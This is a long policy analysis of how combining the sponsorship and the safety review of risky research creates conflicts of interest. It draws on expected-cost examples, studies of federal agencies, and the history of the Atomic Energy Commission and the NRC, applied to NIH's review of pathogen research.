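Suppose, using invented figures, that a project has an expected benefit of $50 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outbreak that would do $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, twice the benefit, so society should refuse. But if the sponsor gains an extra $10 million and counts only half of the harm, it weighs $60 million of benefit against $50 million of harm and approves the project.

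An agency has ordinary reasons to count only part of the harm. It can lose no more than its budget and its director's job, while a pandemic can keep harming people in countries that had no say in the experiment. The agency might also escape blame entirely, because investigators often can't prove where an outbreak began.

In this example, society should accept an accident probability of up to 1 in 2,000, whereas the sponsor will accept up to about 1 in 833, which is 2.4 times as high. Both would approve a project safer than 1 in 2,000 and refuse one riskier than 1 in 833, so they disagree only about projects in between. A biased agency could therefore look sensible for years, because it would still refuse the most alarming proposals and approve the harmless ones.

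Uncertainty makes the bias even harder to see. One expert might put the chance of an accident at 1 in 500 and another at 1 in 5,000. Both society and the sponsor would refuse the project at the higher estimate and approve it at the lower one. An agency that wants the project only has to find the second expert more convincing. It can then approve the project using society's own rule, with r at zero and all the harm counted.

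The four routes affect different parts of the calculation. Credit, blame for delay and the embarrassment of cancelling are all part of r. Enthusiasm for the field raises the estimate of B. A reviewer who believes the project is worth $110 million will approve it without any selfish motive, so asking her to disclose her interests will reveal nothing. Control over information affects whichever figures the sponsor supplies, and if the sponsor doesn't refer the project, the special reviewers never do the calculation.

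The same arithmetic applies to safety measures. If better containment would cost $30 million and remove $50 million of expected harm, society should want it. A sponsor that pays the full cost but counts only half of the harm would value the benefit at $25 million, so it has a reason to do without the containment. This incentive matters because NIAID, not the HHS group, wrote the final conditions into each grant and enforced them.

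An over-cautious sponsor has a negative r. Suppose the accident probability is only 1 in 10,000, so that the expected harm is $10 million against the same $50 million benefit, and the project is clearly worth doing. Officials who count all the harm will still reject it if they expect bad publicity that would cost the agency the equivalent of $45 million, because that leaves only $5 million of benefit to weigh against the $10 million of expected harm.

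The calculation shows that a fairly small private gain and a moderate discount on other people's losses are enough to reverse a decision. Reviewers can't use it to decide whether to approve a real experiment, because nobody knows p or H with any confidence, and many people would want a wide margin of safety against a pandemic instead of a comparison of averages.

### Projects that the reviewers never see

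Bias in referral may do more damage than bias in judgement. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a sponsor considers 400 pathogen projects. Forty meet the definition for special review, and the sponsor refers four of them. Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake will never see the other 36.

A better reviewer can't make up for projects the sponsor never refers. A perfect reviewer who sees only four of 40 projects judges four correctly, while a mediocre reviewer who sees all 40 and judges half of them correctly gets 20 right. Many of the 36 unreferred projects might be acceptable, and the loss would be smaller if the sponsor had referred the four most dangerous. But a sponsor that wanted to protect its favourite projects would hold back those four.

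One remedy is for auditors from outside the sponsor to draw a random sample of the 396 projects that the sponsor did not refer and check whether any should have gone to special review. If the auditors recognise every such project in their sample, the expected results are as follows:

| Share of unreferred projects audited | Projects audited | Missed projects found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 40 | About 4 |
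| 25% | 99 | 9 |
| 50% | 198 | 18 |
| 100% | 396 | 36 |

An audit of about 40 projects doubles the number that get a proper review, from four to about eight. Another 32 or so that need one still go without, so a small audit is a poor substitute for honest referral. It is much better at exposing a bad referral process. If the sponsor has missed 36 projects, a random sample of 40 has only about a 2% chance of containing none of them. If four turn up in the sample, the auditors can estimate that the sponsor missed roughly 40 in all.

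Small audits are worse at detecting small failures. If the sponsor had missed four projects instead of 36, a sample of 40 would contain none of them about 65% of the time, and the auditors might wrongly conclude that the sponsor had missed nothing. Program officers who know that an outsider may check their files also have a reason to refer doubtful cases, though the strength of that reason depends on what happens to officers who make mistakes.

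The audit works only if the auditors and the sponsor share a clear definition. With a phrase as loose as "reasonably anticipated", the sponsor could dispute every case the auditors found. The audit also requires a list of all the projects the sponsor considered.

### When a legislature should separate two tasks

If combining sponsorship and review creates these problems, a legislature could give the two tasks to different agencies. Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, uses a mathematical model to examine when it should. In his model, the legislature sets budgets and can promise rewards for success, but it can't see how an agency divides its money between tasks. The agency may spend the money on the task it prefers, or do less work and keep the leftover money.

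Whether the legislature should assign research and safety to separate agencies depends on how much the agency values success at each task. Suppose the legislature values a success at either task at 1. If the agency values a research success at 1.5 and a safety success at 0.7, the legislature should separate the tasks, because giving each agency its own budget keeps safety money from being spent on research. If the agency values them at 0.8 and 0.7, it wants less of both than the legislature does, so the legislature should keep the tasks together and offer an extra reward for succeeding at both.

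Ting applies this to the American military. The Air Force has traditionally preferred to bomb targets far behind the front line, while the Army and the Marines care more about aircraft that support ground troops. If the Air Force had to do both, he argues, it would probably divert resources from ground support to bombing distant targets. This gives Congress a reason to let the Army and the Marines keep their own aircraft, even if the overlap looks wasteful.

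The case for separation fits a funding agency that cares more about research than Congress does. But Congress likes medical research too, and it isn't obvious that NIH wants more of it than Congress would with the same information. The model also relies on rewards for visible success, and Congress can learn very little from a year without an outbreak about how carefully NIH reviewed its grants. Separate budgets might still help, since they would at least stop an institute from spending safety review money on another grant.

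Ting deliberately leaves out any practical advantage of having one agency do both tasks. Carrigan's formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) includes that advantage. He finds that competing missions do confuse an agency about its priorities, but that combining them can still work better than separating them if the work requires coordination. He also finds that coordination matters more in the same situations where the confusion is most harmful. So a severe conflict between two missions is not enough to show that different agencies should handle them.

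### Evidence from power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested whether American regulators treat public bodies more gently than private ones. They used records from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates both. For air pollution, they compared about 4,100 public and private power plants and hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For drinking water, they compared 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, about 89% of them publicly owned. They adjusted for differences such as facility size and local poverty, and for state and year.

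| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Plants and hospitals breaking air pollution rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Plants and hospitals with high-priority air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations by water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Air violators receiving any sanction | 1% less likely | No |
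| Air violators receiving a fine | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Water violators facing formal enforcement | 3% less likely | No |

The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is fairly consistent, although some of the differences are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the plants and hospitals broke air rules in a typical year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the comparison to other large air polluters, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that regulators punish public violators less is weaker, because only the result for fines is significant.

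Their explanation is largely political. A private company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while the manager of a public hospital must persuade politicians to find the money. A fine on a public body also falls on the public that the regulator is meant to serve. The EPA could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business. Public bodies also have allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam and then got an exemption through legislation.

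The EPA neither owned the plants nor picked them for funding, so this is not a study of sponsor review. In one respect, that makes the result more worrying for people who hope that separating the reviewer from the sponsor will solve the problem, because a separate regulator still seems to have gone easier on government facilities, at least on fines. In *Environmental Regulation*, a short summary for policymakers, Teodoro and Konisky (2015) suggest remedies such as compliance subsidies, stronger leadership in the regulated agencies and different incentives for regulators.

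State-owned facilities probably come closest to sponsor review in these data, since state agencies do much of the day-to-day enforcement. But Konisky and Teodoro did not separate state from federal enforcement. When they divided the facilities by level of government, their results on penalties were mixed, probably because some of the groups were small. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against drawing simplistic conclusions.

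The findings are less relevant to university grants than to NIH's own laboratories, which are government facilities that another agency might have to inspect or punish. They also concern violations of existing rules, where an inspector can usually establish what happened, whereas a P3CO reviewer had to predict the result of an experiment not yet done.

### Evidence from 144 federal agencies

Carrigan asked more directly whether agencies that combine regulation with other jobs perform worse. He used ratings from the George W. Bush administration, whose White House budget examiners assessed nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008 with input from the agencies. He combined the scores for whether programmes had achieved their goals into one figure for each of 144 agencies, giving more weight to programmes with larger budgets.

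Agencies that ran both regulatory and non-regulatory programmes scored lower on average than agencies that only regulated or did not regulate at all. The difference remained after controlling for the agencies' political leanings, funding and parent departments. Running several kinds of programme does not seem to explain the difference, since agencies that combined different non-regulatory jobs mostly did no worse than others.

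Carrigan's results only partly fit the argument made by critics of sponsor review. If an agency sacrificed safety to help its favoured projects, its regulatory programmes should score badly and its other programmes well. Carrigan found that agencies combining regulation with other work did equally poorly on both, which looks more like confusion about priorities than a bias towards promotion. Research agencies may be different, because staff at a grant-giving institute can have little doubt that funding research comes first. They may therefore suffer less from confusion and more from bias.

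The ratings are a limited measure of safety because they record whether programmes met their stated goals, not whether anyone prevented a disaster. An agency could meet its goals for decades while accepting too much risk. A biosafety committee inside a grant-giving institute also might not have counted as a regulatory programme. Finally, the comparison can't rule out that Congress gives combined missions to agencies whose work is already harder.

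Carrigan also challenges the critics in his dissertation on the Minerals Management Service, arguing that political and public preferences, not just an agency's internal conflicts, can determine which of its goals come first. If politicians and voters want more drilling, they can press a separate safety agency to allow it too. In his later book, *Structured to Fail?* (2017), he argues that giving a regulator competing missions is sometimes better than separating them.

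A later article is closer to a research funder's situation. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) found that federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to take conflicting positions towards the same people or companies. The problem was typically worst when an agency had to both support and restrain them. Staff in such agencies were less sure how their work related to the agency's priorities, which partly explained the poor results.

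Carrigan suggests that reformers concentrate on agencies that must support and restrain the same people. NIAID is in this position when it funds a virologist and must also decide whether her experiment is too dangerous. Carrigan does not conclude that every such agency should be split, because separating the missions can leave one neglected or make coordination fail.

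## The Atomic Energy Commission and the split of 1974

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had both promoted and regulated the nuclear power industry for two decades. Richard Ebright and other critics of NIH cite the split as a precedent for pathogen research. The history only partly supports them, because Congress separated the two jobs for commercial power stations but let the government keep setting the safety rules at its own nuclear sites.

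### How one commission got three jobs

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member civilian commission, to make the material for nuclear bombs and to develop and test new weapons. The AEC owned all of that material and the plants that made bomb components. Private companies could not use atomic energy commercially, so the AEC had no industry to regulate.

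In 1954, a new act let private companies build and run reactors. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, trace the change mostly to officials' fear of losing America's lead in nuclear technology to Britain or the Soviet Union. Congress told the AEC to "encourage widespread participation" in peaceful atomic energy and to protect the public from its radiation. The AEC now had to build weapons, promote nuclear power and regulate it.

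The AEC had a dual mandate over private power stations. At the weapons plants and national laboratories, it was also the sponsor. It owned the sites, hired contractors to run them and decided what was safe. In 1969 the AEC had about 7,200 employees, while its contractors had about 125,000, according to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992).

Utilities hesitated to build reactors, which cost more than coal plants and might have accidents. From 1955 the AEC offered them research in its own laboratories, subsidies for their own research and seven years' free use of government-owned fuel. It also tried not to burden them with rules. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, feared that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

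A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied under this programme in January 1956 to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC's own staff were more optimistic, because the utilities had promised to run tests. In August the commissioners voted three to one to let construction begin, on condition that the utilities settle the safety questions before running the reactor. Harold Vance, one of the majority, conceded that the commissioners would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

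The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told Congress weeks before the vote that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. It offered a copy to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, but only if the members kept it confidential, and they refused. The committee's staff then considered whether to give the promotion and regulation of nuclear power to separate agencies. They advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead wrote the expert panel into law, made its reports on licences public and required a public hearing for every reactor.

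In 1961, the AEC moved its regulatory staff out from under the general manager, who ran day-to-day operations, and placed them under a director of regulation who reported directly to the commissioners. Two years later, it moved them to a different location. The regulators no longer answered to the manager responsible for developing reactors, but the same five commissioners still had final authority over both regulation and development.

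### The accident study that the AEC did not publish

In 1957 the AEC's Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated how much harm a reactor accident could do, in a study called WASH-740. In the worst case, a reactor lost its cooling water, and both the emergency cooling and the containment (the sealed building around the reactor) failed. About 3,400 people would die and property damage would reach $7 billion, according to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The AEC polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure.

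The Joint Committee asked for an update in 1964. Congress would soon have to decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government insured reactor owners beyond what private insurers would cover. The AEC hoped the damage estimates would fall, but they rose because newer reactors were larger and held more radioactive material. Brookhaven now projected damage of $17 billion and significant contamination of 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, also cites a figure of up to 45,000 deaths.

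The AEC hoped to put these numbers in context by showing that such an accident was very unlikely. One contractor used the few operating records available to estimate at most one major accident in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two accidents a year among 1,000 reactors. Another method, which combined expert judgement with failure data, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor per year. If every major accident did $17 billion of damage, the first estimate would mean an expected loss of up to $34 million per reactor per year, and the highest figure from the second method would mean $170. The regulatory staff decided that the estimates were useless.

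The AEC showed drafts of the update to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, and the committee's members asked the AEC to withhold the results from the public. Commissioner John Palfrey objected at first. The AEC was considering reactors in large cities while telling Congress that the industry still needed government insurance. Palfrey told his colleagues that they were calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations" but too big for reactor companies to bear.

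In June 1965 the commissioners told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study, but they gave no figures. Chet Holifield, who led the committee, had endorsed a draft of the letter. Palfrey went along with the decision, and when an activist asked for the study, he replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated".

Walker thinks the AEC withheld little of value to engineers, since the update contained no important new method. He still concludes that the agency's commitment to nuclear development "compromised the integrity of its regulatory program". The staff had tried honestly to do the calculation, but the commissioners controlled who saw the result, and they consulted the industry before they told the public. Holifield's part in the decision also suggests that a separate agency might have come under similar pressure,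 because the committee overseeing it also wanted nuclear power to grow.

### Emergency cooling and the Calvert Cliffs ruling

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. Engineers had expected containment to hold even then, but in 1966 the AEC's experts realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through it. Public safety therefore depended on the emergency system that floods the core with water, and the AEC had very little evidence that this system worked.

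The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho for safety research, but it diverted money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, over the protests of its regulatory staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Ting's model predicts this kind of diversion when one agency controls the budgets for two tasks and prefers one of them.

In preliminary tests in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers heated a simulated core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break. The tests did not prove that emergency cooling would fail in a power reactor, because the simulated core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real one, and differed in other ways. But the results contradicted what engineers'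 methods predicted for such an accident. Walker and Wellock report that the AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee. The agency issued interim standards in June 1971, before its task force had finished studying the problem.

The AEC lost an important court case the next month. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to consider how their decisions would affect the environment. Under the AEC's rules, it would rely on other agencies' assessments and discuss most environmental issues at a licensing hearing only if someone raised them. Environmentalists challenged these rules in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. A federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of the law "makes a mockery of the Act".

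The AEC had feared that environmental reviews would delay new plants, as one would expect of an agency that promoted nuclear power. But its regulators were also overworked. Between 1965 and 1970 their caseload grew by about 600% and their staff by about 50%, so even an agency with no promotional duties might have resisted the extra work. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, chose not to appeal, and told the industry that the AEC would now act as "a referee serving the public interest".

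Meanwhile the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, attacked the interim cooling standards as too vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had similar doubts. The AEC opened public hearings in early 1972. They took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. Wellock describes how the AEC's experts disagreed in testimony and how opponents accused the agency of stifling a dissenting staff witness. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim standards, and the hearings damaged the AEC's credibility more than its technical case.

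The AEC did not always side with the industry. In 1971 it proposed cutting the radioactive releases it allowed from power plants by a factor of about 100, despite objections from companies and many radiation experts. By then, many of its critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits.

### What Congress separated

According to the NRC's own history, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. Critics wanted a stricter regulator, while the industry wanted faster licences. The AEC itself requested a legal separation in 1973. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing, presumably so that plants would open sooner.

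President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian licensing and regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over development and the weapons work. Both agencies opened on January 19, 1975, and ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in October 1977, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

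### The government's own sites

Congress ended the dual mandate over private power stations but, with a few exceptions, gave the NRC no authority over the government's weapons plants and national laboratories. The agency that owned those sites and paid their contractors continued to write and enforce their safety rules.

In 1989 the majority staff of a Senate committee reported that officials had learned in the late 1940s that radiation releases from the bomb factories threatened workers' health, and had decided not to tell the workers. More than 600,000 people had worked at the plants over 45 years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989). The secrecy of weapons work made such a decision easier to hide, so the sponsor's interest may not have been the only cause.

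In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body of up to five experts, to watch over the weapons sites. The board can inspect a site, demand information and hold hearings. It sends recommendations to the energy secretary and publishes them, and the secretary must publicly accept or reject each one. If the board sees an imminent or severe threat, its recommendation also goes to the president, who decides what to do. But the board cannot order a change, fine a contractor or close a plant, and it has no authority over the department's civilian laboratories.

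The Energy Department came close to accepting outside safety regulation in the 1990s. An advisory committee set up under Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary recommended in 1995 that outside agencies regulate safety at nearly all of the department's nuclear sites. In 1996 the department announced that it would seek to transfer nuclear safety regulation to the NRC in stages, and the two agencies ran trials at three sites. The NRC concluded that it could regulate such sites largely under its existing rules. The department concluded that the costs would outweigh the benefits and dropped the plan in 1999, under a later secretary, Bill Richardson. Congress could have imposed outside regulation but did not, so in practice the department decided whether to give up control over the safety of work it sponsored.

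Outside agencies can regulate federally owned facilities. The NRC, for example, licenses the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors. Weapons sites are harder to regulate, partly because of secrecy and partly because they have old buildings that weren't designed to meet a licensing standard.

### Whether the split worked

Walker and Wellock credit the split with making it harder for development priorities to override safety judgements. They wrote as NRC historians but are frank about the failures of both agencies.

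The new agency soon had a serious failure. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut the emergency cooling water to a trickle, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, very little radiation escaped, and studies over two decades found no rise in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

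Like the AEC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid less attention to small failures. It had inherited this focus along with the AEC's regulatory work, and becoming independent did not change it. Malfunctions similar to the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny said the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. After the accident, the NRC stationed at least two inspectors at each plant site and set up an office to study operating experience.

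Critics on the other side accuse the NRC of stopping construction. Energy Department officials complained in 2025 that the federal government had "stymied" advanced reactors, according to BIC Magazine's *DOE announces new pathway to test advanced reactors*. The timing gives this complaint some support, since utilities had ordered no new plants for eight years by 1986.

But other evidence counts against blaming the split for the decline. Under the AEC, the average wait for a construction permit had already grown from about one year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970. In the nine years after August 1980, the NRC gave full-power licences to more than 40 reactors, most of which had received construction permits in the mid-1970s. Utilities also faced high costs, slower growth in demand and public opposition. An agency does have a reason to be too cautious if it gets no credit when a plant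 opens and most of the blame if it melts down, but it isn't clear from the record how much of the decline such caution caused.

### Changes to the NRC since 2024

The NRC has become less separate from the promotion of nuclear energy since 2024. That year, Congress told it in the ADVANCE Act to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit civilian nuclear energy. President Trump went further in February 2025, when he ordered independent agencies to submit their regulatory decisions to the White House before finalising them. In May 2025 he ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12. The May order enforces these deadlines by limiting the fees that the NRC can recover, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026).

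In June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Soon afterwards, a member of the administration's cost-cutting team reportedly said he expected the NRC to "rubberstamp" designs that the Energy Department had approved. Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that both sides misunderstand the agency's history. In his view, the NRC must be independent of the industry but has never been wholly independent of the rest of the government. This distinction is useful, but it is less reassuring when the rest of the government is promoting the industry.

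Ho Nieh, who became chairman of the NRC in January 2026, says that it remains an independent regulator. He also defined success for the agency as "shovels in the ground", according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Construction starts are easy to count, so they will probably take priority if Biber is right that agencies favor measurable goals.

The NRC is also losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that 510 employees had left in 16 months and only 59 had joined, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* that an internal document proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40%. Officials said the cuts would not affect the inspectors stationed at plants. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, compared the danger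 to the situation in Japan before the Fukushima accident, when the plant's owner inspected itself and overlooked safety problems.

In November 2026 the NRC published a rule that sets strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Another rule published that month narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose warning about the Detroit reactor the AEC kept from the public in 1956. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would keep the reviews required by law and concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It would lose its power to recommend a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

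None of this proves that American reactors have become less safe. Deadlines can remove pointless delay, and applicants must still meet the NRC's safety requirements. But an agency with fewer experienced reviewers and a fixed deadline has less time to investigate doubts about safety.

### Reactors without an NRC licence

Since 2025 some private developers have been able to test reactors without an NRC licence. The Energy Department opened a pilot scheme for them that June under another of Trump's orders. According to Power Magazine, the scheme relies on an exemption in the Atomic Energy Act for reactors built under contract with the department. The department chose ten companies. Their test reactors "will not require Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing", according to its call for applications, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025).

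The developers pay all the costs of building, testing and dismantling the reactors. In return they get a quicker safety review and a fast track to an NRC licence if they want to sell the design. The department therefore has a dual mandate over the projects, much as the AEC had over private power stations, rather than sponsoring them as it does a national laboratory.

Trump wanted three of these reactors to reach criticality, meaning a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. The Department of Energy presented the scheme as proof that its process gets results, and said that four designs had received preliminary safety approval in less than a year. *First reactor reaches criticality under DOE's nuclear pilot program* (Acharya, 2026) reports that the first reactor, built by the Californian company Antares, had reached criticality by June 5. The president's public deadline gives the department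 a strong reason to approve designs quickly. But these are test reactors, and engineers need to test new designs before anyone can license them for commercial use.

The results will also influence later reviews, because a rule the NRC completed in October 2026 lets companies applying for a commercial licence reuse analysis and test data from Energy Department and Defense Department projects. The NRC says it will still evaluate each application independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Nieh had told senators that the NRC would not repeat the Energy Department's fuel tests. Repeating good tests would waste money, but relying on them would mean that the Energy Department, which promotes the reactors, supplied much of the NRC's evidence, as NIAID did when HHS reviewed its grants. The NRC would need enough experts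 to notice what the tests had left out.

### How closely pathogen research matches

The AEC's history has several parallels in the P3CO framework. Both the AEC and NIAID received advice from expert reviewers whose findings the public could not see. Both agencies also had to apply loose standards. The AEC asked whether it had "reasonable assurance" that a reactor would be safe, and NIAID asked whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to create a dangerous pathogen.

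Unlike NIH, the AEC could not keep a project from review by deciding not to refer it, because every private power reactor needed a licence. Utilities paid for most of the construction, whereas NIH pays for the experiments it reviews. The AEC's licensing powers came from a statute and applied to companies whether or not they took its subsidies, while the P3CO framework covered only research that HHS proposed to fund.

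| Activity | Who pays | Who decides whether it is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial reactor, 1954–74 | A utility, sometimes with AEC help | The AEC |
| Commercial reactor since 1975 | A utility | The NRC |
| Weapons plant since 1988 | The Energy Department | The Energy Department, with public advice from the safety board |
| Pilot reactor since 2025 | A private developer | The Energy Department |
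| Risky pathogen research under P3CO | NIH | NIH, with confidential advice from HHS on projects that NIH refers |

The weapons plants are therefore a closer match for NIH than the power stations are. At Hanford, a plutonium complex in Washington state, the government paid for the work, wanted the product, hired the contractor and set the safety rules. NIH has much the same position in its own laboratories, and a similar one when it funds a university. Congress did not change this arrangement in 1974, so critics who want an NRC for pathogens are asking for independent regulation that Congress has never fully applied to the government's own nuclear work.

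The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a more modest precedent. Like the HHS review group, it can only advise, but it is not part of the department that runs the sites, it chooses what to examine, and the energy secretary has to answer it in public. HHS could have given its reviewers similar independence and publicity without giving them a veto.

Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would create an independent board whose approval agencies would need before funding high-risk research. The board would fund no research itself, which makes it more like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, created when Congress abolished the AEC, than the AEC, which owned the bomb factories, funded the research and judged its safety. Steven Quay, a physician and biotech executive who supports the bill, nonetheless predicted that historians would compare it to the creation of the AEC in 1946, according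 to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Dr. Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act to Oversee Gain-of-Function Research*. He meant that both would put a powerful technology to work only for the benefit of Americans, and he praised the bill for taking decisions about risk away from the scientists who do the research.

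## Kinds of separation between sponsor and reviewer

It is hard to say whether the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is independent, because it chooses what to inspect at the weapons sites but can't make the Energy Department fix anything. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a power station, yet the White House dismissed one of its commissioners in 2025. Both bodies are independent in some ways and dependent in others, so it is more useful to ask five narrower questions about any reviewer:

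- Who refers cases for review?
- Who decides?
- Who appoints and removes the reviewers?
- Who pays them?
- Who can see the evidence?

A reviewer can be well separated from the sponsor in some of these ways but not in others. For instance, the HHS group that reviewed pathogen projects under the P3CO framework was outside NIH, but it received only the projects that NIAID referred and could only give advice.

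Another kind of separation is between investigating and deciding, which HHS adopted for research misconduct, such as faking data. The 1999 annual report of its Office of Research Integrity (ORI) explained that the inspector general would carry out any federal investigation, ORI would recommend a finding, and the Assistant Secretary for Health would decide. The accused scientist could then appeal to a separate board. This protects scientists from being judged by an investigator who has spent months on the case and wants a result, but everyone involved still works for HHS.

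The power to remove a reviewer probably matters more than the power to appoint one, because an appointment happens once while the threat of dismissal lasts as long as the job. Control over the reviewer's budget can also weaken review without anyone interfering in a decision, since a reviewer with too few staff will open fewer cases. Reviewers also need access to the sponsor's evidence, and outsiders need to see enough of the reviewers' work to judge it.

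### From recusal to outside audit

Recusal creates the least distance between sponsor and reviewer. The *Human Research Subject Protections Act of 2000*, a bill that never became law, would have required it on institutional review boards, the committees that must approve studies on human volunteers. Recusal does not change the fact that a hospital running a study often also runs the board that approves it.

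An agency can go further and give its reviewers a separate office, as the Atomic Energy Commission did for its regulatory staff in 1961. These reviewers have their own manager, but the head of the agency still settles their disputes with the people who fund or promote the work. If the office moves out of the agency but stays in the same department, the department's secretary, who oversees both sides, settles those disputes.

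When reviewers work in a different department from the sponsor, the only boss they share is the president. CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly enforce the rules on select agents, and both own laboratories that hold these agents. To reduce this conflict of interest, they have inspected each other's laboratories. This costs little because both already employ trained inspectors, but inspectors who are strict with the other agency one year may expect it to be strict with theirs the next.

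An independent commission has its own legal powers and staff, and its members usually serve fixed terms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is one, and the Life Sciences Research Security Board proposed in Senator Paul's bill would be another.

Auditors are often more independent of the sponsor than any other reviewer. GAO works for Congress, so no department can tell it what to find. Auditors can also start a review without a referral. But they usually start after the agency has spent the money or an accident has happened, and most can only recommend changes. They should therefore supplement other reviewers, not replace them.

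These arrangements are listed from least to most distance between sponsor and reviewer, but greater distance does not always mean more power. A departmental office that can open its own cases and suspend research may stop more dangerous work than a more distant commission that can only advise.

Congress has also protected some reviewers inside the government by law. HHS OIG's *Report of OIG Review of Allegations of Interference in OHRP Compliance Determination* (2014), by the department's inspector general, lists several examples. An inspector general reports only to the head of a department or the deputy, and even the head may not block an investigation. Another law protects the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates banks, from intervention in enforcement. The inspector general had not examined how well these protections work. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors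 general, including the one at HHS, so a law against blocking investigations may do little to protect an inspector general from dismissal.

### Moving human-subjects protection out of NIH

The closest precedent for moving pathogen review out of NIH is the protection of volunteers in medical studies. Until 2000, an office within the NIH director's office, the Office for Protection from Research Risks, enforced the rules protecting them. In 1999, an expert panel convened by NIH's director, Harold Varmus, concluded that the office was "financially and politically dependant" on the agency whose research it regulated, according to California Healthline's *OPRR*. The panel saw "both the appearance and the actuality of a conflict of interest".

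Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial that September. The Congressional Research Service lists his death among the events that drew scrutiny to the rules before the move.

In June 2000 HHS closed the NIH office and created the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which reports to the Assistant Secretary for Health. HHS's *Statement of Organization, Functions, and Delegations of Authority* (2000) left oversight of laboratory animals at NIH. HHS secretary Donna Shalala said she would choose OHRP's director with advice from the Assistant Secretary, according to Relias Media's *OIG issues follow-up report on human subjects*. Formal control over the reviewers therefore moved from NIH to HHS, its parent department.

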